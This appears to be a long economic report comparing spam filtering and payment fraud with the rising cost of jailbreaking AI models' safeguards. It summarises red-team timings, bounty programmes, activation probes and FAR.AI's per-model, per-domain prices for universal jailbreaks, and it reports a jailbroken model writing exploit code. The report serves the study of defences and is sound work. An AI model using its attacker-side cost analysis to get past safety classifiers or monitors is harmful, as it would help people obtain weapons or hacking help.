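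Better filters probably led to more spam. If half as many messages get through, a spammer who pays almost nothing per message can send twice as many. Kanich and colleagues say this happened, and cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day. They also cite a 2003 newspaper investigation of a spammer who made 360 sales of a herbal stimulant per million messages, while Storm made 0.08 sales per million. The products differed and the older figure is anecdotal, but a gap of about 4,500 times suggests that the return on each message had fallen greatly.

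This fall affected some spammers more than others. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million messages, so at that price the pharmacy campaign would have cost over $25,000 and earned less than $3,000. At Graham's upper limit of 15 responses per million, if every response was a $100 purchase, the same service would have brought in $1,500 for $80. By 2008, a spammer who hired a sender would have lost money on a campaign like this one, while a group with its own botnet could still make a profit.

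Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were such a group, because the pharmacy and malware campaigns used the same address lists. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the pharmacy campaign would have earned about $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously. The pharmacy would probably have received about half of this.

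The kind of person who sent spam did change. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) describes a shift from independent spammers with their own online shops to a specialised industry of merchants, botnet operators and advertisers. That counts as a changed outcome for this report's question, though the shift didn't mean less spam. It is also hard to credit filters alone, since blacklists pushed spammers towards botnets too. As in the illustration with the $15,000 search cost, the people who dropped out were probably those with the least at stake.

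Rao and Reiley also estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That ratio of about 100 to 1 may be too low, because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. The cost would have been much higher if companies hadn't invested in filtering.

A filter that reduces this cost by 1% therefore saves Americans as much as all the world's spammers take in, which is a strong reason to buy one even if it doesn't deter any spammers.

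### Charging for messages and cutting off hosts

A charge per message would have made spam more expensive to send, which filters didn't do. Storm's pharmacy campaign earned $7.86 per million messages, or less than a thousandth of a cent each. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have exceeded the campaign's entire revenue, while someone who sends 50 emails a day would pay less than 20 cents a year.

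Gates's calculation puzzle uses up the sender's computer time, but a spammer with a botnet sends from other people's computers. In the pharmacy campaign, 31,348 hijacked machines were instructed to send an average of about 11,000 messages each. If each message had required ten seconds of calculation, a machine would have needed about 31 hours to send its share, so the puzzle would hardly have slowed a campaign that lasted 26 days. But a charity emailing a newsletter to a million subscribers would have needed one processor for 116 days or would have had to rent many of them.

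A charge in money has a similar weakness if the hijacked computer's owner gets the bill. Neither kind of charge became a general requirement for sending email. Prince (2009) notes in *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* that spam was still a nuisance to companies and consumers five years after Gates's speech.

Cutting off the spammers' servers had a much larger immediate effect. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the machines that controlled several of the largest botnets. In November 2008, McColo's internet providers disconnected it, and spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight. Within months, spam was back to about its earlier level.

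The hijacked computers remained after the shutdown, so the operators needed only new control servers and replacements for the machines they couldn't recover. Kanich and colleagues had estimated that Storm's malware campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 machines a day. The McColo shutdown shows that a single action outside the filter can reduce spam far more than a better filter can, but that the effect doesn't last if spammers can easily replace what they lost.

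### Following the money

If ease of replacement matters, defenders should look for whatever spammers would find hardest to replace. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues searched for it in *Click Trajectories* by tracing spam from the email to the delivery of the goods. Between August and October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web links from spam. They visited the sites and grouped them by the sales programme behind them. In a typical programme, independent spammers bring in customers for a commission of 30% to 50%, and the programme handles the payments and the goods.

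They then placed over 100 orders for drugs, replica luxury goods and software, and learned from these purchases which banks received the money. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

| What the seller needs | Share of the largest supplier | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% | Often less than $1, within minutes |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | From $30 a month, or hijacked computers, on demand |
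| Card payments | Over 60% | At least five days, setup fees and money held back by the provider |

A spammer who loses a domain can immediately buy another from a different registrar, a company that sells domain names. The largest registrar is therefore a worse target than the largest bank, though the second column makes them look almost equal. Levchenko and colleagues argue that defenders should count both the price of a replacement and the income lost while waiting for it. Banks are harder to replace because few of the thousands that exist knowingly accept this kind of business, and only Visa and Mastercard reach enough Western customers.

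This was a prediction, because hardly anyone had tried to cut off the banks in a coordinated way. Soon afterwards, Visa tightened its rules for risky merchants, and brand owners began to report sellers of counterfeit goods to the card networks, which could then fine the banks involved. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programmes over two years to see what happened.

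A focused campaign against counterfeit software led to what the researchers call the "decimation" of its online credit card sales. Less carefully executed action against pharmacies had weaker effects, though it still caused some programmes to close. Others turned to riskier ways of taking payment or completed fewer orders, and the surviving merchants developed countermeasures. The evidence is a comparison over time, not a controlled experiment, so other pressures may have contributed. It also concerns sales, so it doesn't show how many fewer messages people received.

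Losing a bank is expensive for a risky merchant because the bank holds back part of the merchant's income, often 10% for 90 to 180 days, in case customers demand refunds. If a seller makes $1 million in sales a month and the bank holds 10% for 180 days, the bank has about $600,000 of the seller's money at any time. The seller may lose all of it if the bank closes the account for fraud. This makes L, the loss if caught, large in the entry condition, and no text filter can impose such a loss. Banks also charge risky merchants 10% or more per sale, while a low-risk shop might pay under 2%, so tighter rules can raise c as well.

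Action against a bank account also largely avoids the problem of mistakes, which limits how strict filters can be. Investigators can buy the product and check whether it is counterfeit before acting, and a mistake affects one merchant instead of thousands of people's mail. In the earlier example, the sender almost stopped adding words once the provider could be strict with little harm to itself. Something similar may have happened here, since brand owners could pursue every counterfeit seller they found and annoy only that seller's customers.

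Cutting off spammers' access to banks makes selling drugs by email less attractive, but it doesn't directly affect people who use email to hijack computers or steal passwords. The postcard campaign sold nothing, so it needed no merchant account. Per message, it was also about 47 times as successful at getting people to run its program as the pharmacy campaign was at getting them to buy.

### Judging the sender

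Email providers can also filter messages by sender rather than wording. The oldest common method is a blacklist of internet addresses that have sent spam. Kanich and colleagues compared Storm's machines with one such list. Of the roughly 41,000 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point, and most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions. Half of the machines listed later were added within an hour and a half.

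This was very fast, and mail servers that used such lists rejected much of Storm's spam without reading it. But in Palant's view, botnets had already made checks on addresses and identities almost irrelevant. Each hijacked home computer has its own address and an innocent owner, so a spammer can use one identity until it is blacklisted and then switch to another. According to Kanich and colleagues, blacklists were also one reason spammers built large botnets.

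Authentication addresses a different weakness in email, where anyone can write any address in the "From" line. A domain's owner can publish a list of the servers that may send its mail and add a digital signature to each message. The receiving provider checks both and can reject forgeries. According to *Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast*, a year after Gates's prediction Microsoft was already working on an authentication scheme called Sender ID and better filters, and was using more than 100,000 Hotmail accounts as traps for spammers.

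Authentication was long optional for most senders. In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring it of all bulk senders. They must also make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low.

These rules make it much harder to impersonate a bank or a shop by using its exact domain. They don't prove that a sender is honest, since a spammer can authenticate a domain that cost less than a dollar. They help against ordinary spam mainly by tying each message to a domain that the provider can track. Complaints then accumulate against that domain, and a new domain starts without a good reputation. A spammer can still get around this by stealing an established account, or by buying many new accounts and using each one sparingly.

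The price of accounts therefore matters. Google (2015) reports that it made its accounts 30% to 40% more expensive on the black market by studying how criminals register them in bulk. This is progress, but a higher price stops only buyers who were already close to losing money, though after years of filtering that may have included quite a few spammers.

The sender's identity has become more important in spam filtering because the wording of a message is now easier to change. In 2003, Graham thought that spammers would struggle to rewrite their pitches in innocent language, and that their software couldn't help because "it would take AI to do that". Language models now write fluent messages in any style, so clumsy wording and phrases repeated across thousands of emails are no longer reliable signs of spam.

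Writing a different text for every recipient still costs money, and bulk spam earns very little per message. Suppose a model costs 10 cents per million tokens and each message takes 100 tokens. A million different messages would then cost $10 to write, more than Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per million messages. A spammer could avoid most of this cost by reusing each text many times or by running a model on hijacked machines. But individually written messages make most sense for frauds that earn far more per victim than pharmacy spam does. The link, the sending domain and the need to get paid are the same whether a person or a model writes the text.

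### Did the filters win?

The filters did work for most people with an account at a large provider. Gmail let through the most spam of the three large providers tested, but it delivered only about 68 in a million of Storm's pharmacy messages to the inbox. If the aim is to protect readers, Graham was right about his method, and the $20 billion cost of spam shows the value of that protection.

He was wrong that spammers would stop. They sent more messages, moved their pitches to websites and kept earning money from people with weaker filters. The biggest sudden fall in spam volume came when a hosting company, McColo, was disconnected, and sellers most clearly lost business when their merchant accounts were closed. Measures like these have a better record than filters of reducing spam's volume and earnings, although the effect of disconnecting McColo soon wore off, and closing merchant accounts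 worked much better against software sellers than against drug sellers.

Filtering and payment pressure can reinforce each other. A merchant who makes $1,500 from a million messages can pay higher bank fees and replace a few lost accounts, but one who makes $8 has almost no room for additional costs. Kanich and colleagues concluded from Storm's thin margins that spammers might be vulnerable to new defences, and filters had probably done much to make those margins thin.

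Like an internal safeguard, a check of the sender's identity relies on something the attacker can't simply type into the message. But the sender's identity isn't necessarily connected to the message's purpose, and a stolen account passes the check whatever the message contains. For an AI provider, the closest equivalent to this check is account enforcement, which can ban a user without reading the model's activations.

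The bank account is a better parallel to the coupling argument. A seller can remove every suspicious word from an email and still make the sale, but can't remove the payment without giving up the income. Supporters of probes hope that an attacker likewise can't remove harmful content from the activations, because the model needs it to produce a useful answer.

The record of spam suggests that defenders need to target something that is hard to replace as well as necessary. Sellers also needed domain names and web servers, but taking these away achieved little because others were available within minutes. Banks were a weak point because sellers needed them and they were scarce. For a probe to have the same effect, the pattern it reads must be hard for the model to do without and hard to replace with another that carries the same information. The prompt injections that got past a probe while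 the model still followed them suggest that, at least in small models, the pattern can be easy to replace, as domain names were.

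## What it has cost to break AI safeguards, 2023 to 2026

Kanich and colleagues could work out what spam earned because they had infiltrated a working botnet. There is no similar study of criminals who jailbreak AI models. The available figures come from people who break models with permission, and mostly measure F in the entry condition, the hours of expert work or dollars needed to find a jailbreak.

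### From minutes to hours

In 2023 and 2024, jailbreaking a hosted model took most people almost no effort or money, because these models relied mainly on trained refusal and users shared prompts that got around it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that an attack computed on small open-weight models often worked on ChatGPT too, so an attacker could compute one attack and use it against several companies' products.

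Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were text filters on the prompt and the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A revised version raised refusals only slightly and cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

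In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got answers to all eight test questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The 3,700 hours overstate the effort behind that jailbreak because they include the time of the 335 people who failed. An attacker who buys a jailbreak needs only one successful seller, and the person who found the universal jailbreak took about a week at most.

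The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to break a model's safeguards. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems that came out six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as long on the newer one. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that the older model took about ten minutes and the newer one more than seven hours. The team still broke the newer model, as it had broken every other system it tested.

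The ratio partly reflects the difference between reusing a known attack and searching for a new one. The team broke the older model with a public attack that other people had already found, but over those six months that attack stopped being enough.

The amounts are small when converted into pay. The institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn up to about $195,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about $108 an hour, so the cost rose from about $18 to about $760. Among the illustrative attackers whose stakes run from $10 to $1,000,000, that increase raises the share priced out from 5% to 38%. By the standard used here, this would count as a changed outcome, but only for attackers who can do the work themselves or hire someone at that rate. Few people have the skill, and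 those who would sell it to a criminal probably charge more.

The institute's testers also had help that a criminal lacks, so an outsider would probably need longer to break the safeguards. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without some of the guardrails. It also let them read its safety monitors' reasoning, and it switched off some protections so that they could study others separately.

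The time needed to break safeguards also varies widely within the same period. Davies said that on one model, the team took about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those against other harmful requests. Across providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes these differences to investment in particular safeguards, not to smarter models. In a public competition that the institute helped run, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness between models.

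### The timings of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Davies's team broke OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice, The New York Times reported. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported a six-hour break of GPT-5.5, presumably the same one. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

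Another 40-fold increase would have raised the time from seven hours in 2025 to about 280. The two results aren't directly comparable, though. Cybersecurity is harder to guard than biology because dangerous requests resemble defenders' everyday work. Davies also says his team's methods get more sophisticated whenever the defences improve. The time can therefore stay at around six hours while both sides improve, and a person using last year's methods might fail altogether.

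OpenAI prepared its next model, GPT-5.6, more thoroughly. It used over 700,000 hours of A100 chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's system card reports that the UK institute nevertheless found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed these jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

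Penligent adds that the jailbroken model seemed to do as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill. This suggests that the jailbreak tax (the performance a model loses when jailbroken) may be close to zero on long hacking tasks, whereas Zhu and colleagues' preliminary test found a loss of about 40% on long biology tasks.

Searching is also becoming cheaper through automated methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the AI Security Institute announced in February 2026.

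### What FAR.AI paid

In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI through the companies' programming interfaces. They ran the same attacks on every model and reported the cost of breaking its safeguards in dollars. They built the attacks from 67 known techniques, most adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500.

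The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Running every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers dropped weak attacks early. An attack first had to work on four of eight requests in a domain, and then on half of 24 others. It counted as universal if it then worked on at least 75% of all 72.

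This is a strict standard, because an attack that works 60% of the time is still very useful to someone who needs eight answers and can rephrase the questions. The automated graders made it stricter. Compared with human judges on 600 replies, they counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology, they missed a third of real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a biology attack that always worked would score only 67% and fail the test.

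That weakens one of the more reassuring results, that none of the four newest models had a universal biology jailbreak. But the graders passed ten biology attacks on the older Grok 4.3, so their misses can't have been spread quite so evenly, and Grok 4.5 does seem better protected in biology than its predecessor.

The headline price is simply

average cost = money spent on random search / number of universal jailbreaks found

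Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each, which works out to roughly $3,700 and $5,000 in total. The red-teamer's judgement mattered far more than money. Of the 500 attacks the red-teamer chose by hand, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker with the same experience would have needed only one or two tries. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

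A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for someone who tests each candidate briefly, drops the weak ones and stops at the first that passes a full test:

cost = c · [8 + s·(103 − 8)] · (V / W) · R

c is the price of one attempt, and s is the share of candidates that pass the brief test of eight requests. The full test takes 103 requests. V is the number of candidates, and roughly W of them would pass both tests. R is at least 1 and rises when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

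Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 5% of candidates pass the brief test, one in 100 passes both, and R is 2. Testing a candidate then takes 12.75 attempts on average and costs about 26 cents, and the first working jailbreak costs about $51. The estimates for the real models follow.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
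| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The two methods can rank the same safeguards differently. FAR.AI's summary for general readers, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives cybersecurity as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the second estimate, cybersecurity is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. This may be because many of its cybersecurity jailbreaks were near-copies, which the simple average counts in full and the second estimate gives less weight. The order of the models is more reliable than any single price, because it stayed the same whenever the researchers varied their assumptions.

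The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The formula converts that share into a minimum cost. A longer unsuccessful search would have raised the limit, even with the same safeguards. The test does not show whether finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the same method would cost $15,000 or $15 million.

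A different method could also be much cheaper. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adjusts to the target's responses, because running such a search against each model would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. For example, GPT-5.5 withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but the UK institute had earlier broken it with six hours of work, worth about $650 at the rate used above. OpenAI had updated its safeguards in between, and the $650 excludes computing, so the difference in method doesn't explain the whole gap between the two figures. Still, a developer that relied on the $14,200 could badly overestimate what a skilled person would have to spend.

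### The suspension of Fable 5

These prices are a poor guide to how much a break harms the defender. In June 2026, Anthropic lost the use of its best model over a jailbreak it considered nearly worthless to an attacker.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

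The reason was the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, which had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security in its letter but gave no details of its concern.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Internal and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had said at the launch that no provider could rule out narrow ones. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no leading company could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent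 process set out in law.

Later tests supported Anthropic's factual claims about this break. Every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, so the finding would probably get the lowest rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

The government's caution is still defensible. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, and the public model differed from it only in its safeguards. When someone gets past those safeguards within three days, an outsider can't tell at first whether the method works only for harmless requests or for much more. Checking takes time, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. But a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, because it would have left the method available to any American.

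The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic had agreed to actively look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity. By then OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns.

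One narrow break closed a product for almost three weeks and left its users, who by Anthropic's account number in the hundreds of millions, with a classifier that raises more false alarms.

The spam models include the harm from a missed attack but not a regulator's response to it. In the email example, the provider loses 8 when a disguised message gets through. If a regulator's response raised that to 40, and neither side committed in advance, the provider would be indifferent between the two thresholds when

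40 × (share of the time the sender adds words) = 2

The sender would then add words 5% of the time, down from 25%, because the provider would have a much stronger reason to be strict. This reasoning applies to attackers who want the model's output. Someone who wants publicity or revenge would gain from the regulator's response itself, so a harmless jailbreak would become more valuable to them.

### How much of the rise comes from inside the model

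Much of the documented rise came before the leading companies are known to have used probes. The classifiers Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 took text as input. Davies credits the 40-fold increase to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers around the model and extra training for robustness. This report counts the training as an internal safeguard, but Davies doesn't say how much each measure contributed.

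FAR.AI's results would be more informative if it were clear which of the tested models had probes. For several of them, it isn't.

| Model | Probe in use? | Universal jailbreaks found in FAR.AI's random search |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Not known | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google runs probes on Gemini, but perhaps not on the interface tested | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apparently not | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, for cybersecurity | 0 |
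| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not known | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Probably | 0 |

OpenAI added activation classifiers for cybersecurity abuse with GPT-5.6. The security company NeuralTrust describes them as new to that generation. OpenAI also uses a cascade. When the activations look suspicious, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. Anthropic's announcements for Fable 5 mention only classifiers and don't specify what they read. Fable 5 probably had a probe too, since Anthropic had used one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses one on Fable 5.1.

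If NeuralTrust is right, GPT-5.5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks without a probe, so a provider can reach that level of protection with other safeguards. The UK institute's team broke GPT-5.5 in six hours and GPT-5.6, in some rounds, within hours, so its timings don't show a clear difference between the two generations either. A probe could still have made GPT-5.6 considerably harder to break, because "within hours" is very imprecise and the testers had improved in the meantime.

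Gemini appears to show the reverse, since it has probes and was still cheap to break. Kramár and colleagues describe Google's probes as running on user-facing versions of Gemini, which may not include the programming interface that FAR.AI used. And because the probes are designed to detect cyberattacks, they wouldn't be expected to stop a request about explosives. Gemini's cybersecurity safeguards did cost more to break, at $581 compared with $307 to $393 in the other three domains that broke, which is what we would expect if the probes had helped. But Grok, which isn't known to have probes, shows much the same pattern, at $206 for cybersecurity compared with $102 to $164 in other domains. Cybersecurity jailbreaks may just have been harder to find with these techniques.

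The companies that use probes also tend to spend heavily on other safeguards. Before Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. A comparison between companies therefore can't separate the effect of probes from the effects of text filters, training and the staff who fix whatever the testers find.

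Cunningham and colleagues made the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Their red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on the cascade with a probe and found no universal jailbreak. That cascade also had a lower rate of serious vulnerabilities than the text-only one, but the counts were tiny. If the observed rates were accurate, a study would need about 8 million queries on each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly 40 times as many as the researchers had on the system with the probe.

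The best recent evidence on safeguards trained into the weights comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new methods of robustness training. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries per success with Astra and between two and three with Sol.

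This is a substantial improvement, and it can plausibly be credited to an internal safeguard because the figures describe what the model itself refuses. However, they come from a fixed set of tests and don't measure what it takes to find a new attack. They also don't show how much protection Astra's training adds beyond the filters around the model, since the two layers may stop many of the same attacks.

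OpenAI has also trained Astra so that it can refuse more borderline requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk. Like the second check in the email example, this adds strictness with less inconvenience to ordinary users, who don't face the extra refusals. How well it works depends on flagging the right accounts, and an attacker with a new or stolen account may get the more lenient treatment.

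A provider could measure how much a probe adds by testing the same model with the probe on and off, using comparable red-teamers for each version and adjusting the remaining filters to keep the false-positive rate the same. Such an experiment is feasible, since OpenAI has already let the UK institute switch off individual protections during tests. Until someone publishes one, the evidence supports giving internal safeguards, mostly training, some of the credit for making jailbreaks harder, but there is no reliable figure for what probes have added.

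### Spam and jailbreaks side by side

A search cost of $14,200 is more than five times what the observed part of Storm's pharmacy campaign would have earned. That cost would matter little to an extortionist who expects a six-figure payment, and someone planning a mass killing isn't trying to make a profit.

Fixing defenses quickly hurts a spammer, who needs a way past the filter that keeps working for millions of messages, far more than it hurts someone who needs only eight answers about a weapon. Criminals who jailbreak a model for scams or malware need its help week after week, so their situation is much closer to the spammer's.

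| | Bulk spam | Jailbreaks of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Volume needed | About 12 million addresses per sale in Storm's pharmacy campaign | Perhaps eight answers for a weapon, but continuing access for most criminal businesses |
| Cost structure | A small cost for every message, at most about $80 per million from a hired sender | A search that costs from under $100 to over $14,200 by FAR.AI's methods, then little for each reuse |
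| Feedback | A test account shows which messages reach the inbox | A refusal shows that an attempt failed, but the monitor's score stays hidden and repeated attempts can lead to a ban |
| Speed of repair | Each provider can retrain its own filter, while weaker filters elsewhere stay open | The provider can update the model's safeguards for all users at once, and restored Fable 5 with a new classifier in under three weeks |
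| Harm from one success | Usually a moment's annoyance, sometimes a stolen password or a hijacked computer | Nothing beyond what public tools offer in the mildest cases, many deaths in the worst |

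## Where blocked attackers go next

If a better safeguard drives an attacker from one AI model to another, the first provider records less misuse, but the victim may be no safer. This displacement is the main way a strong safeguard can fail to reduce total harm. No single AI provider can see it happen. Banks add up fraud losses across cards, transfers and whole countries, so they should be able to see when criminals switch from one kind of fraud to another.

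Banks, like AI developers, have moved their checks inwards. A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a copy works as well as the original. A chip generates a new code for each transaction, which makes copied data virtually useless, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

### What chip cards did

British banks began rolling out chip cards with PINs in 2004. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* puts the rollout's cost at £1 billion to £2 billion. Fraud losses within Britain soon fell sharply, but cards still had a magnetic stripe, and criminals copied the stripe and used the copies in countries without chip terminals. They also used stolen card details online, where no terminal reads the chip. Total losses rose above their 2004 peak, according to American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections*.

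The table combines figures from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* with later figures from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the British banks' trade body.

| Losses on British cards | 2008 | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £169.8m | £47.6m | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Online, phone and mail order | £328.4m | £226.9m | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| All card fraud | £610m | £365.4m | £618.1m | £594.9m |

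The chip nearly eliminated the fraud it was designed to stop, but only after other countries adopted it too. Counterfeit losses were still rising four years after the British rollout began but have since fallen by 97%.

It is less clear that the same criminals moved online. Between 2006 and 2008, online fraud rose by 54%, but counterfeiting rose by 72%. Both had fallen sharply by 2010, so online fraud was shrinking just as counterfeiting became much harder. Online fraud nearly doubled over the next six years, but people were also buying far more online, so some of that increase would probably have happened without chips.

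Card fraud fell from 0.14% of the value of card purchases in 2004 to 0.12% in 2008, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, and to 0.057% in 2025, according to UK Finance. Losses in pounds are about the same as in 2008, although prices have risen by more than half since then.

### The American exception

From October 2015, American card networks made any shop without a chip terminal bear the loss if someone used a counterfeit chip card there. The share of in-person debit and credit card spending in which a terminal read the card's chip rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

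Losses from counterfeiting fell at first, from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016 (Federal Reserve, 2018). But the improvement on debit cards did not last. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, counterfeit fraud losses per $100 spent in person fell from 9.0 cents in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents in 2021. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) gives 8.0 cents for 2023. In Australia and France, the figure was around 0.1 cents in 2021.

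American terminals still accept a card's magnetic stripe when its chip fails. On these networks, which don't require a PIN, fraud with lost or stolen cards tripled from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.8 cents in 2023. An AI provider has a similar problem if some route to its model bypasses the monitor.

Online debit fraud surged in many other countries after they switched to chip cards, but not in the United States. On the large American networks, it rose more slowly in the two years after 2015 than in the two years before. The Kansas City Fed suggests that criminals had little reason to move online because they could still commit fraud in shops, and that American companies already had fairly advanced tools against online fraud. The first explanation fits the idea of displacement well, since attackers who are rarely blocked don't need to go elsewhere.

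A wider Federal Reserve survey, which included credit cards, found a different result for the first year. American Banker's *Noncash payments fraud is on the rise* reports that the overall rate of card fraud was nearly flat from 2015 to 2016, while in-person fraud fell notably and remote fraud rose significantly. Displacement may therefore have been stronger on credit cards than on debit cards.

### Europe checks the payer

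European law goes further and requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. Customers must prove their identity in at least two independent ways, for example with a password and a phone. For remote payments, the code is valid only for the specific amount and recipient.

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* compares payments with and without this check. Within the European Economic Area, card payments without it had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024. When the shop's payment provider was outside the area, where the law may not require the check, the rate without it was three times as high.

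These comparisons don't prove that authentication caused the difference, because banks choose which payments to exempt. Among credit transfers, authenticated payments have more fraud than unauthenticated ones, probably because banks exempt the safest payments. The data also start in 2022, after the rules took effect, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

The EBA and ECB suspect that fraudsters target the exemptions, because most kinds of exempt remote card payment had fraud rates above the 0.033% average for all card payments. But remote payments had a higher average fraud rate, 0.091%, and several exempt categories were close to or below it. This weakens the evidence for deliberate targeting.

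Criminals can also get past the check by persuading the customer to complete it. Payments by manipulated customers made up 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud rose by 24% to €2.5 billion, so losses from manipulation grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly. The EBA (2025) concludes that authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for and that manipulation will need different measures.

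Britain has a similar pattern. Fraudsters now trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes, but they get less from each card. The average loss per case of remote card fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. Total losses hardly changed, so the checks seem to have made criminals work harder for about the same money.

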